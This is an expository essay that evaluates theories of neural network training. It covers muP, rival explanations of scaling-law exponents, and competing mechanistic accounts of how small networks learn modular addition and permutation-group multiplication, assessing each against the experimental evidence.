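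The theory doesn't fully explain this success. It implies that the best learning rate converges as the network gets wider, but transfer is useful only if this happens at practical widths. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few summary statistics of the network converge quickly and approximately determine the best settings. Other researchers have extended the method from width to depth.

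The two limits are about equally elegant in their assumptions. Both make the width m infinite, and for a network with one hidden layer the main difference is whether we divide the output by √m or m. If elegance includes having a solution that fits on one line, the kernel limit is clearly more elegant, because the feature-learning limit is much harder to analyse. But the feature-learning limit describes more of the networks that people care about. Researchers discovered this by measuring whether hidden activity changes during training and how accuracy changes with data, and they could not have inferred it from the form of the two theories.

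### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues see µP as part of a wider theory of training that they call learning mechanics. They cite five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. First, some simplified networks can be solved exactly. Second, limits such as infinite width can be informative. Third, simple formulas describe overall quantities, as scaling laws do for the loss. Fourth, theorists can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training. Fifth, different networks often behave alike.

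Two of the seven aims, simplicity and testable predictions, came up earlier. The theory should also start from first principles, be mathematical, give a single account of training, representations and weights, be useful to engineers, and make clear where it fails. The kernel theory met several of these aims in the infinite-width limit and still failed to describe most real networks, so a theory has to be judged in large part by its predictions.

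Together, the five lines are weaker evidence than they might seem. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Daniel Kunin, another author, described them as success stories. Simon recalled that the list began as advice for young researchers. A field that tries many approaches will have some successes whether or not a single theory explains them. Researchers have also made little use so far of one line's results in another. µP is the best exception, since a theory about infinite width led to a prediction about learning rates. Simon told Imbue that he hopes researchers will eventually link the separate areas of progress, so most of the unification is still a goal.

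Another objection is that learning mechanics has mostly recovered facts that experimenters already knew. The edge of stability is an example. When gradient descent with learning rate η moves down a valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more if λ is greater than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, this happens above a curvature of 200. Experimenters found that when they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists then explained that training doesn't diverge at this point because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

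Simon and colleagues could reply that the known fact is still strong evidence because the threshold of 2/η has no free parameters. They report that later versions of this theory also closely predict the path of the weights, which goes well beyond the original observation. This reply works for a specific derivation that others can check, but not for the whole programme, because theorists can choose which simplified network or limit to study after they know what they want to explain.

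µP is their best answer, because it gave engineers a rule that they could test on larger models. A sceptic can point out that engineers might have found the rule by trial and error, or from a rough argument like the one above about dividing by m. If so, its success supports the rough argument but adds little support for the rest of learning mechanics. Simon told Imbue that developers used µP a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but he gave no figures.

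A harder test would be to predict the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the architecture before anyone measures it. Simon and colleagues call this a decisive test of theories of scaling but acknowledge that no theory yet predicts these exponents reliably in realistic settings. Even if learning mechanics passed this test, it would not explain which algorithm a particular network had learned. Simon and colleagues leave that question to mechanistic interpretability and hope that a theory of training will give that field firmer foundations.

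### Are finite networks approximations to infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues list as an open question whether finite networks are rough versions of infinite ones. Engineers who simulate flowing water divide it into a grid of cells, and a finer grid usually gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation. According to the discretisation hypothesis, width and depth work like the fineness of the grid. Making a network finite saves computation but typically makes it perform worse. Simon told Imbue that he had shown this for random feature models, but these train only their last layer and learn no features.

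Simon and colleagues say that the hypothesis would be false if finite size gave a general benefit that "cannot be achieved any other way". Vyas and colleagues found networks that got worse as they got wider, but this does not show such a benefit, because a different infinite limit might provide it too. Their networks used the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, whereas under µP a wide network can keep learning features.

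This condition makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever a finite network beats one infinite limit, a defender can look for another limit that does better. There are many, because depth, data and learning rate can also go to their limits. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its defenders named the limit in advance and predicted how quickly networks approach it as they grow.

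## Several simple theories of neural scaling laws

As a network grows, its loss on new data usually falls along a smooth curve that fits a short formula:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α)

Here N is the number of weights. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large network because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A sets the scale of the rest of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as N grows. Doubling the network removes about 22 per cent of the reducible loss (L − E) if α is 0.35, but only about 5 per cent if α is 0.076. A formula of the same shape describes how the loss falls with the amount of training data. Engineers use these scaling laws to estimate how well a large model will do before they pay to train it.

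Nobody designed neural networks to follow a power law, so theorists have proposed several explanations for why they do. In each, they derive the power law from a different cause, using only a few assumptions.

### Four routes to a power law

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the shape of the data. Photographs are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but photographs of a head that can only turn and nod lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, in that space. Suppose the data lie on a manifold of d dimensions, and a network with N weights in effect cuts it into about N patches and fits a linear function to each. Halving the width of the patches requires 2^d times as many patches, and it reduces the error within each to a quarter. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it falls to a sixteenth. The loss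 therefore scales as N^(−4/d).

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a network learns separate skills, called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) lists their assumptions: networks learn discrete computations, they learn the most useful ones first, and how often they use each one falls as a power of its rank. If the skill of rank k has frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), a network that knows the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−a). If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the exponent α equals a. With a = 0.5, for example, going from 100 skills to 400 halves the remaining loss.

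*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains scaling by superposition, the representation of more features than a model has dimensions. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of words and word fragments as directions in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, so they interfere with one another. In a model of width m, random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and no arrangement can do much better when there are far more directions than dimensions. If the loss comes from this interference, it also falls as 1/m.

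*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) bases its scaling law on two statistics of text. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from earlier ones, and the more of them it can use, the less uncertain it is. Suppose that using the last n tokens leaves the uncertainty above its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). To use a token n places back, the model must first detect the correlation between tokens that far apart, which weakens as n^(−β). In a training text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. The model can therefore only use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), and substituting this distance for n gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

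| Supposed cause | The loss falls with | Exponent | What should change the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | Number of weights | 4/d | Data of a different dimension |
| Skills learned in order of use | Number of weights | a | How steeply the use of skills falls off |
| Superposition | Width | 1 | Very little, if superposition is strong |
| Statistics of language | Amount of text | γ/(2β) | A different kind of text |

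### Why the curve itself is weak evidence

All four theories make a power law nearly certain, so observing one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of them. Philosophers of science would say that the evidence underdetermines the choice between them. The theorists also knew about the power law when they built their theories, and would presumably have dropped any assumption that led to a different curve.

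The theories based on skills and on language statistics derive a power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. This helps only if someone can measure the power law in the data separately, because that measurement then fixes the exponent predicted for the loss.

Even an exact exponent is little evidence for the manifold theory on its own, because the dimension d is a free parameter until somebody measures it separately. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of their language models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.076. The manifold theory then implies that language has about 4/0.076, or 53, dimensions. An exponent of 0.1 would have implied 40, and the theory would have fitted just as well. Sharma and Kaplan therefore measured the dimension and the exponent independently in small networks that learned to imitate random "teacher" networks,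 whose properties they could vary, and the results agreed with the theory. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models.

The exponents are also less certain than they look. Kaplan's formula had no term for the irreducible loss, E. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted results from six models of the open Pythia family and found that including E nearly doubled the exponent. For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to find the best balance of size and data, a fit that includes E gives an exponent of about 0.35. Under the manifold theory, that would imply that language has about 11 dimensions instead of 53. Other differences between the models may account for some of this gap, but a theorist still needs to know which exponent to explain.

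This also affects the skills theory. Michaud and colleagues automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills by grouping those with similar gradients. They tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law that matched the measured exponent. But according to Barkeshli and colleagues, Michaud and colleagues left out E when they fitted that exponent to the Pythia results. If the true exponent is nearly twice as large, the match may be a coincidence.

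The skills theory does make a prediction that is harder to adjust. A network needs enough examples of a skill to learn it, so the time to learn the kth most common skill should be proportional to k^(1+a). After S training steps, the network should have learned about S^(1/(1+a)) skills, and its loss should fall with an exponent of a/(1+a). The exponent for size is a, so a researcher can measure it and calculate the exponent for steps. If the exponent for size is 0.35, the exponent for steps should be about 0.26. This is mutual-information unification, and measurements could show that the prediction is false. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the theory often predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the exponent for steps.

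The superposition theory predicts that loss falls as a power of model width, with an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of open language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They fitted a separate constant for each family and each test text to absorb the loss that doesn't depend on size. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla. Both are close to 1 but about two standard errors low. These models also get deeper as they get wider, and the theory covers only the errors that come from representing words, so some of the agreement may depend on how depth happens to contribute.

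Liu and colleagues also report that the directions these models use for their output tokens have an average squared overlap of roughly 1/m. This is weaker evidence, because random directions have the same average, so an untrained model would give the same result. It shows that the models have the geometry the theory requires, but not that this geometry causes the loss.

### Predicting the exponent from the text

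Cagnetta and colleagues tried to predict the exponent without fitting anything to the scaling curve. They used two datasets, TinyStories (short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). For each, they needed β, which describes how correlations fade with distance, and γ, which describes how uncertainty falls as context grows.

They estimated β by counting. For each distance, they compared how often every pair of tokens occurred that far apart with how often it would by chance, and summarised the strongest pattern in one number. Counting doesn't work for γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length and most occur only once or never. So they trained language models on the text and measured how the loss on the next token fell as the models were given more preceding tokens.

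| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, shortest fit (95% interval) | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit (95% interval) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, the theory implies that a model needs about 3.4 times as much text to double the distance over which it can use context, and that this doubling removes about 20 per cent of its reducible loss. To test the predictions, Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on increasingly large slices of the text and fitted the exponent to the first 5 points on the resulting curve, then to the first 6, and so on. The fits to the fewest points agree very well with the predictions. On TinyStories, the fitted exponent falls as more points are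 included, until it barely overlaps the predicted range. They expect some decline, because the derivation fails once the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can take in.

To estimate how much this agreement should count, we can compare the language theory with a vague rival that predicts only that each exponent lies between 0 and 0.5, with every value equally probable. If we treat all the errors as normally distributed, the shortest fits favour the language theory by a factor of about 110, and the longest fits by about 28. That is good evidence, much better than the factor of 1 from the shape of the curve. But a rival that also predicted exponents near 0.15 would do nearly as well, and the two predictions are themselves only about one and a half standard errors apart.

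The theory passed a further test that uses the same two numbers, β and γ. For each distance n, a curve shows how a model's loss when predicting a token from the previous n tokens changes as its training text grows. The curves for different n look quite different, but if the theory is right, dividing the amount of text by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make them lie on top of each other, and they nearly do. When Cagnetta and colleagues tried values of β outside its margin of error, the curves no longer lined up.

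The one exception was models built like Meta's LLaMA and trained on TinyStories, whose curves fitted together best with a β of about 0.65. The formula predicts an exponent of 0.25 from that β, but the measured exponent still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain the mismatch.

The formula has no free parameters in the sense that nobody adjusted γ or β to improve the prediction, but γ comes from trained models, as does the scaling curve. The theory therefore connects two facts about how models learn a text, one about context length and the other about the amount of data. This limitation would be more serious if γ varied with the model, but Cagnetta and colleagues found consistent values in several kinds of network and in a method that only counts phrases, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

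They also had to make choices that a parameter count doesn't include. The correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and another beyond it, and they used the first because their models could not yet use more distant tokens. They fitted γ for WikiText to only three points. They give reasons for each choice, and the derivation is short enough to check, but a prediction for a new text, with the fitting rules fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

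Most of the models had about 98 million weights, and the largest GPT-2-style ones had 600 million. The models could use context only up to a few tens of tokens away, or a few sentences. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted two exponents for real text and so have come closer to passing the test that Simon and colleagues called decisive, but only at a scale that a university laboratory could afford.

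### Scaling laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues instead removed the supposed cause to see whether the effect remained. They generated random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 randomly placed links. Each step of a walk went to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current point. Each point served as a token and each walk as a kind of sentence, and a small language model had to predict the next point.

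Real text contains many power laws. For example, the frequency of words falls roughly as a power of their rank. The random walks had none, since every point had a similar number of links and came up about equally often, and correlations along a walk faded exponentially. The loss still followed power laws, with an average exponent of about 1.03 for the number of weights and 0.75 for the amount of data. An exponential curve with the same number of free parameters had a mean squared error about 7 times that of the power law for the number of weights and 24 times for the amount of data.

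This experiment shows that scaling laws can arise without power laws in the data. The skills theory needs a power law in how often the network uses each skill, and it is hard to see where one would come from when all the steps of the walk are about equally common. But different causes can produce the same curve, so the experiment doesn't show that skills are unimportant in language.

Loss can follow a power law in the amount of data without a neural network. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a program that only counts how often each step occurs has a reducible loss proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of tokens, because of ordinary sampling error. This is a useful null baseline because counting would also produce the result predicted by a theory that says only that loss falls as some power of the amount of data.

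Barkeshli and colleagues also doubt that the manifold theory applies to their walks, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious manifold. This argument is less decisive than the one about power laws. Text also consists of separate tokens, and Sharma and Kaplan still tested their theory on language models. A defender could say that the network places the tokens in a continuous space as it learns, and that the relevant manifold lies there. Measuring the dimension of the network's internal activity would test this defense. Under the manifold theory, the exponent of 1.03 on the walk with 8,000 points implies about 4 dimensions, and the exponent of 0.67 on a smaller one with 1,000 points and 5,000 links implies about 6. If the measured dimensions matched both predictions, the theory would have passed a hard test.

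The study also varied how closely the data resembled language. With the same kind of two-layer network, the exponent for size was 0.98 when each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities matching those in web text. It was 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer language model and about 0.50 for real web text. So the structure of the data affects the exponent, even though it isn't needed to produce a power law.

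Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the fitted exponents changed with the range of sizes included in the fit, and that the random-walk results depended on a careful search for good training settings. They also suggest that the power law for size might disappear if networks of every size were trained perfectly, since small networks often fail because they are hard to train rather than because they are too small. Most of their networks had only two layers.

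### Rivals or different regimes

The theories would be compatible if each described a different kind of network or a different stage of training. The clearest example comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a toy network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. They used weight decay, a training setting, to control how many features the network stored.

With weak superposition, the network stored only the most common features. If a feature's frequency was proportional to its rank to the power −p, the exponent for width was about p − 1. The skills theory gives the same relation, with skills in place of features. The loss followed a power law only when the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features with some overlap, and the exponent stayed close to 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions, including ones that didn't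 follow a power law. It rose above 1 only when a few features were much more common than the others.

In this toy network, the skills theory and the superposition theory are two settings of the same model. To test which applies to language models, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features. Token frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so p is about 1 and weak superposition would give an exponent near 0. Real models improve with width much faster than that, which favours strong superposition, as does the overlap between token directions. The argument is weaker against Michaud and colleagues, whose skills need not be tokens and could have a different distribution.

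Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further in a position paper from June 2026. They borrow the idea of universality from physics, where very different materials can follow power laws with the same exponents. For current language models, they propose:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures how long training has run, weighted by the learning rate, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the irreducible loss. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. The 1/m comes from superposition, and the 1/ℓ comes from averaging out the mistakes of layers that each correct similar errors. The data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃.

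The formula links several facts. The number of weights in these models is proportional to m²ℓ, so if width and depth grow together, the loss should fall as model size increases, with an exponent of 1/3. If each token of training text appears only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, and the exponent for data should also be 1/3. The formula agrees well with three families of models, including Chinchilla, for which published estimates of the exponent for data are 0.28 and 0.37. When Liu and Gore let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, they found values between 0.31 and 0.37. But in most of their fits, they held the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients, and they left out models they considered too small and training runs they considered too short. They accept that the hypothesis needs more verification.

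An exponent of 1/3 for data conflicts with the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu and Gore suggest that both are right, but at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the model is confident about most tokens, and the exponent becomes 1/3. The results may also differ because the two groups studied different quantities. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models on the same text at least eight times, so that the amount of text limited performance, whereas Liu and Gore think the number of training steps is the main limit for large models.

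Both explanations can be tested. Researchers could vary the amount of text and the number of steps separately, and check whether the exponent shifts to 1/3 from the value calculated from the text as the model's predictions become more confident. They could also measure γ and β on the text used for Chinchilla. If β is near 0.9, an exponent of 1/3 would require γ to be about 0.6, roughly twice its value for TinyStories and WikiText.

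Other results make it doubtful that the exponents are as fixed as Liu and Gore propose. Barkeshli and colleagues found that, with the same architecture, the exponent for size was half as large for real text as for simple word pairs. A defender could say that two-layer networks are too small to belong to the class. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Gore co-wrote, describes a toy network trained with 1,024 features. The exponent for training time depended on the data and was as low as 0.09 without superposition, but was about 1 for all the data they tried with it. This second exponent also appears universal, but it is three times the one for language models. The toy network used squared error instead of softmax, so an exponent that is independent of the data may still depend on the loss function.

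Assigning each theory its own regime makes it harder to refute, as the choice of infinite limits does for the discretisation hypothesis. If an exponent of 1/3 is the only sign that a model has entered the universal regime, no exponent can count against the theory. Liu and Gore can avoid this problem because they can measure both the confidence of a model's predictions and its degree of superposition without looking at the exponent. They would need to say how confident a model's predictions must be before the exponent should reach 1/3, and then look for models that pass that point but still follow a different curve.

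## Rival compact explanations of networks that learn arithmetic

Scaling laws describe how a network's loss changes with its size, but not how the network computes an answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have studied that computation most thoroughly in small networks that do arithmetic. These networks have so few possible inputs that a researcher can test them all, and mathematicians already understand the tasks.

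A common task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

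### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles. On a 12-hour clock, the number x would become a point on a circle at an angle of 30x degrees, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. So 9 becomes A = 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 becomes B = 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). The network then combines them using the formulas for the sum of two angles:

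cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The result is the point at 60 degrees, where 2 lies. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score of cos(60 − 30c). The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.87.

A second circle increases the correct answer's lead. If each step on it is 150 degrees instead of 30, 1 and 3 are far from 2 and score −0.87. The scores from both circles add up to 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. With 113 numbers, a single circle would put the correct answer ahead by only 0.0015. The trained network used five circles, each with its own step size, or frequency.

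There are 56 possible frequencies for 113 numbers. The task doesn't require a network to use only a few of them, because a table of the correct answers contains all 56 equally. The formula with five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slightly harming the network's performance.

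Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to study training, by measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies at earlier stages. Its reliance on them grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its performance on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy on new pairs jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. This tested the formula on a new kind of fact, because they had identified the frequencies in the finished network, and nothing about that network guaranteed such a gradual build-up.

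### A second way to add

The angle method, which later researchers called the clock, requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other. Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers can multiply using their attention mechanism, which weights information from each part of the input by an amount that depends on the input.

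Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one ordinary and one with its attention fixed at a constant. Both learned the task and stored the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer used the clock method, but the one with constant attention used a method the researchers call the pizza.

In the pizza method, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies at 210 degrees from the centre. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, the halfway point is at 30 degrees, directly opposite. All the pairs that add up to 2 have halfway points on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network can find the right line using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The score for answer c, at angle C, is approximately:

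|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor is 0.5 for 9 + 5, but 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite and the point halfway between them is the centre. The same happens for 9 + 3, so this circle can't distinguish the sum of 10 + 4, which is 2, from the sum of 9 + 3, which is 0. With 59 numbers, a network can reduce the problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent, while the clock network got all of them.

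The score of the correct answer should depend on the distance between the two inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues found a strong dependence only in the network with constant attention. When they isolated single circles in that network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its output scores and the clock formula explained 75 per cent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like decent support for the clock formula. Removing a frequency would not have exposed that mistake, because it should damage both kinds of network.

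Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks switched from the pizza to the clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. But many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers stored numbers on clean circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of deeper transformers. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

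### One account for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace one large calculation with several smaller ones. To find 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, for example, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4, which leaves a remainder of 2 each time. From 0 to 11, the numbers that leave a remainder of 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 when divided by 4. Only 2 is on both lists, so it is the answer.

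These lists are cosets, sets of numbers that share a remainder. A prime number such as 59 or 113 has no factors to divide by except 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Suppose one circle arranges the numbers from 0 to 10 in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4, 7, 10, 2, 5, 8. A neuron whose activity follows a wave around this circle and peaks at 6 is positive for 0, 3, 6, 9 and 1. On a circle in the usual order, a neuron that peaks at 6 is positive for 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so 6 is the only number for which both neurons are positive.

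The tests covered transformers of both kinds and simpler networks, with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly all neurons followed simple waves, and in many networks replacing the neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. Later layers sometimes needed more complicated waves. But any neuron that follows a wave must be positive on an approximate coset, because every wave is positive over some stretch of its circle. So these results are evidence for the waves, which the clock and pizza accounts already included, but not separate evidence for the remainder theorem.

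McCracken and colleagues also predicted how many frequencies networks need. With 113 numbers, four random frequencies are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer will beat every other by a tenth of its own score. With 12,769 numbers, eight are enough. Squaring the amount of numbers roughly doubles the frequencies needed, so the frequency count should grow with the logarithm of the amount of numbers. They trained networks on a wide range of sizes and found that a logarithmic curve fitted the counts well. The prediction usefully links the task to the network, but they derived it from the clock's score formula, so a supporter of the clock could have made it too. It also doesn't hold for networks with one hidden layer that receive the numbers without a learned encoding. These networks use all the frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

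The best evidence for remainders comes from networks that add modulo 66. They tend to learn frequencies that divide 66 and so give exact cosets, a tendency that neither the clock nor the pizza account predicts. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. They found that networks often learned only one such frequency along with several others, so they relaxed the theory to cover both kinds, which made it apply to more networks but rule out fewer possible results.

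It also leaves out how the network combines its two inputs. McCracken and colleagues reasonably compare what the networks have in common to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. But predicting which sums will fail when part of a network is damaged requires knowing whether that network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

Failing to find a compact explanation is weak evidence that none exists, because whether an explanation is compact can depend on the mathematics researchers use to look for it. Earlier studies found that networks that learned modular multiplication used all the frequencies, which suggested a messier method than for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the frequencies looked messy only because researchers had used waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if we write the numbers as powers. For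 example, when we divide by 7 and keep the remainder, 3² = 9 gives 2 and 3³ = 27 gives 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents and get 3⁵ = 243, which gives 5, as does 12. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, they find that the network uses only a few frequencies.

### Two accounts of shuffling

Researchers also trained networks to combine permutations, or ways of rearranging objects. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and these permutations form a group called S₅, in which combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Given two permutations, the network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second.

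*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes an account based on representations in the mathematical sense, not a network's internal activity. For example, the six possible shuffles of three cards correspond to the six ways of rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle so that it lands on itself. We can write each of these as a two-by-two matrix, and multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. A set of matrices that matches a group in this way is a representation, and it is irreducible if we can't split it into smaller ones.

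On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two shuffles, multiplies the matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For the triangle, it would multiply the product by the inverse of the answer's matrix and add up the diagonal entries. The sum is 2 if the answer is correct, −1 if it is off by a rotation and 0 if it is off by a reflection. Clock addition is a special case because it amounts to combining rotations of a circle. The account is attractive because one formula covers many groups.

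In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different algorithm. Here a subgroup is a set of shuffles in which combining any two gives another shuffle in the set, such as the 24 shuffles of five cards that leave the first card where it is. A coset of this subgroup is the set of all shuffles that move the first card to a particular place, such as the fifth.

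Suppose a neuron has to check whether two shuffles together move the first card to the fifth place. They do if the first shuffle moves that card to the place from which the second takes a card to the fifth. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the second, so that the sum is 0 if the two places match. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second takes a card from place 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron becomes active and counts against every answer that puts the first card fifth. Enough neurons like this can together rule out every answer except one.

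Stander and colleagues examined 128 networks trained on S₅. When they removed the neurons that didn't respond to cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98 or 99 per cent in the other two. They also replaced ReLU with an absolute value. This should lower the loss if the coset account is right, because ReLU turns negative sums into 0, which makes them look like matches. The loss fell, and they knew of no reason to expect this on the representation account.

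They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for a trivial case in which each matrix is 1 or −1. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce much of the evidence Chughtai and colleagues had cited, including output scores that follow the matrix formula. That evidence therefore couldn't distinguish between the accounts. Both were compact and had experimental support, but they differed on whether the network computes a matrix product.

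### Turning an explanation into a proof

We can compare rival explanations of a network by what each lets us prove about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The aim is to prove that a network answers correctly on at least a certain percentage of inputs. Running the network on every input proves this without an explanation, but takes a lot of computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that still guarantees nearly the true accuracy.

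They tested the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. These networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, and copy the number that gets the most attention. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proofs that used this explanation to different degrees, including these three:

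| Use of the explanation | Operations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, every input tried | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Part of it | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Nearly all of it | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation isn't exact, so the proof has to allow for the largest error the unexplained parts of the network could cause. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity. A short but wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee, and one that only lists what the network does gives a long proof.

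### Which account gives a guarantee

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations of 100 networks trained on S₅. They also developed their own explanation, which combines representations and cosets.

The triangle shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose a neuron measures how far to the right one corner of the triangle ends up after a shuffle. This measurement comes from the matrices of the representation, but it is also the same for all shuffles that move that corner to the same place, and these shuffles form a coset. According to Wu and colleagues, each neuron takes this measurement for a pair of corners, one for each input, and the network has neurons for every pair. For S₅, the simplest version replaces the triangle with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

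Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The more common one needs 5 points, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and therefore 100 neurons. The number of points also correctly ranks how often networks learn the other representations. These frequencies were already known, but the account has no free parameter that Wu and colleagues could have adjusted to fit them.

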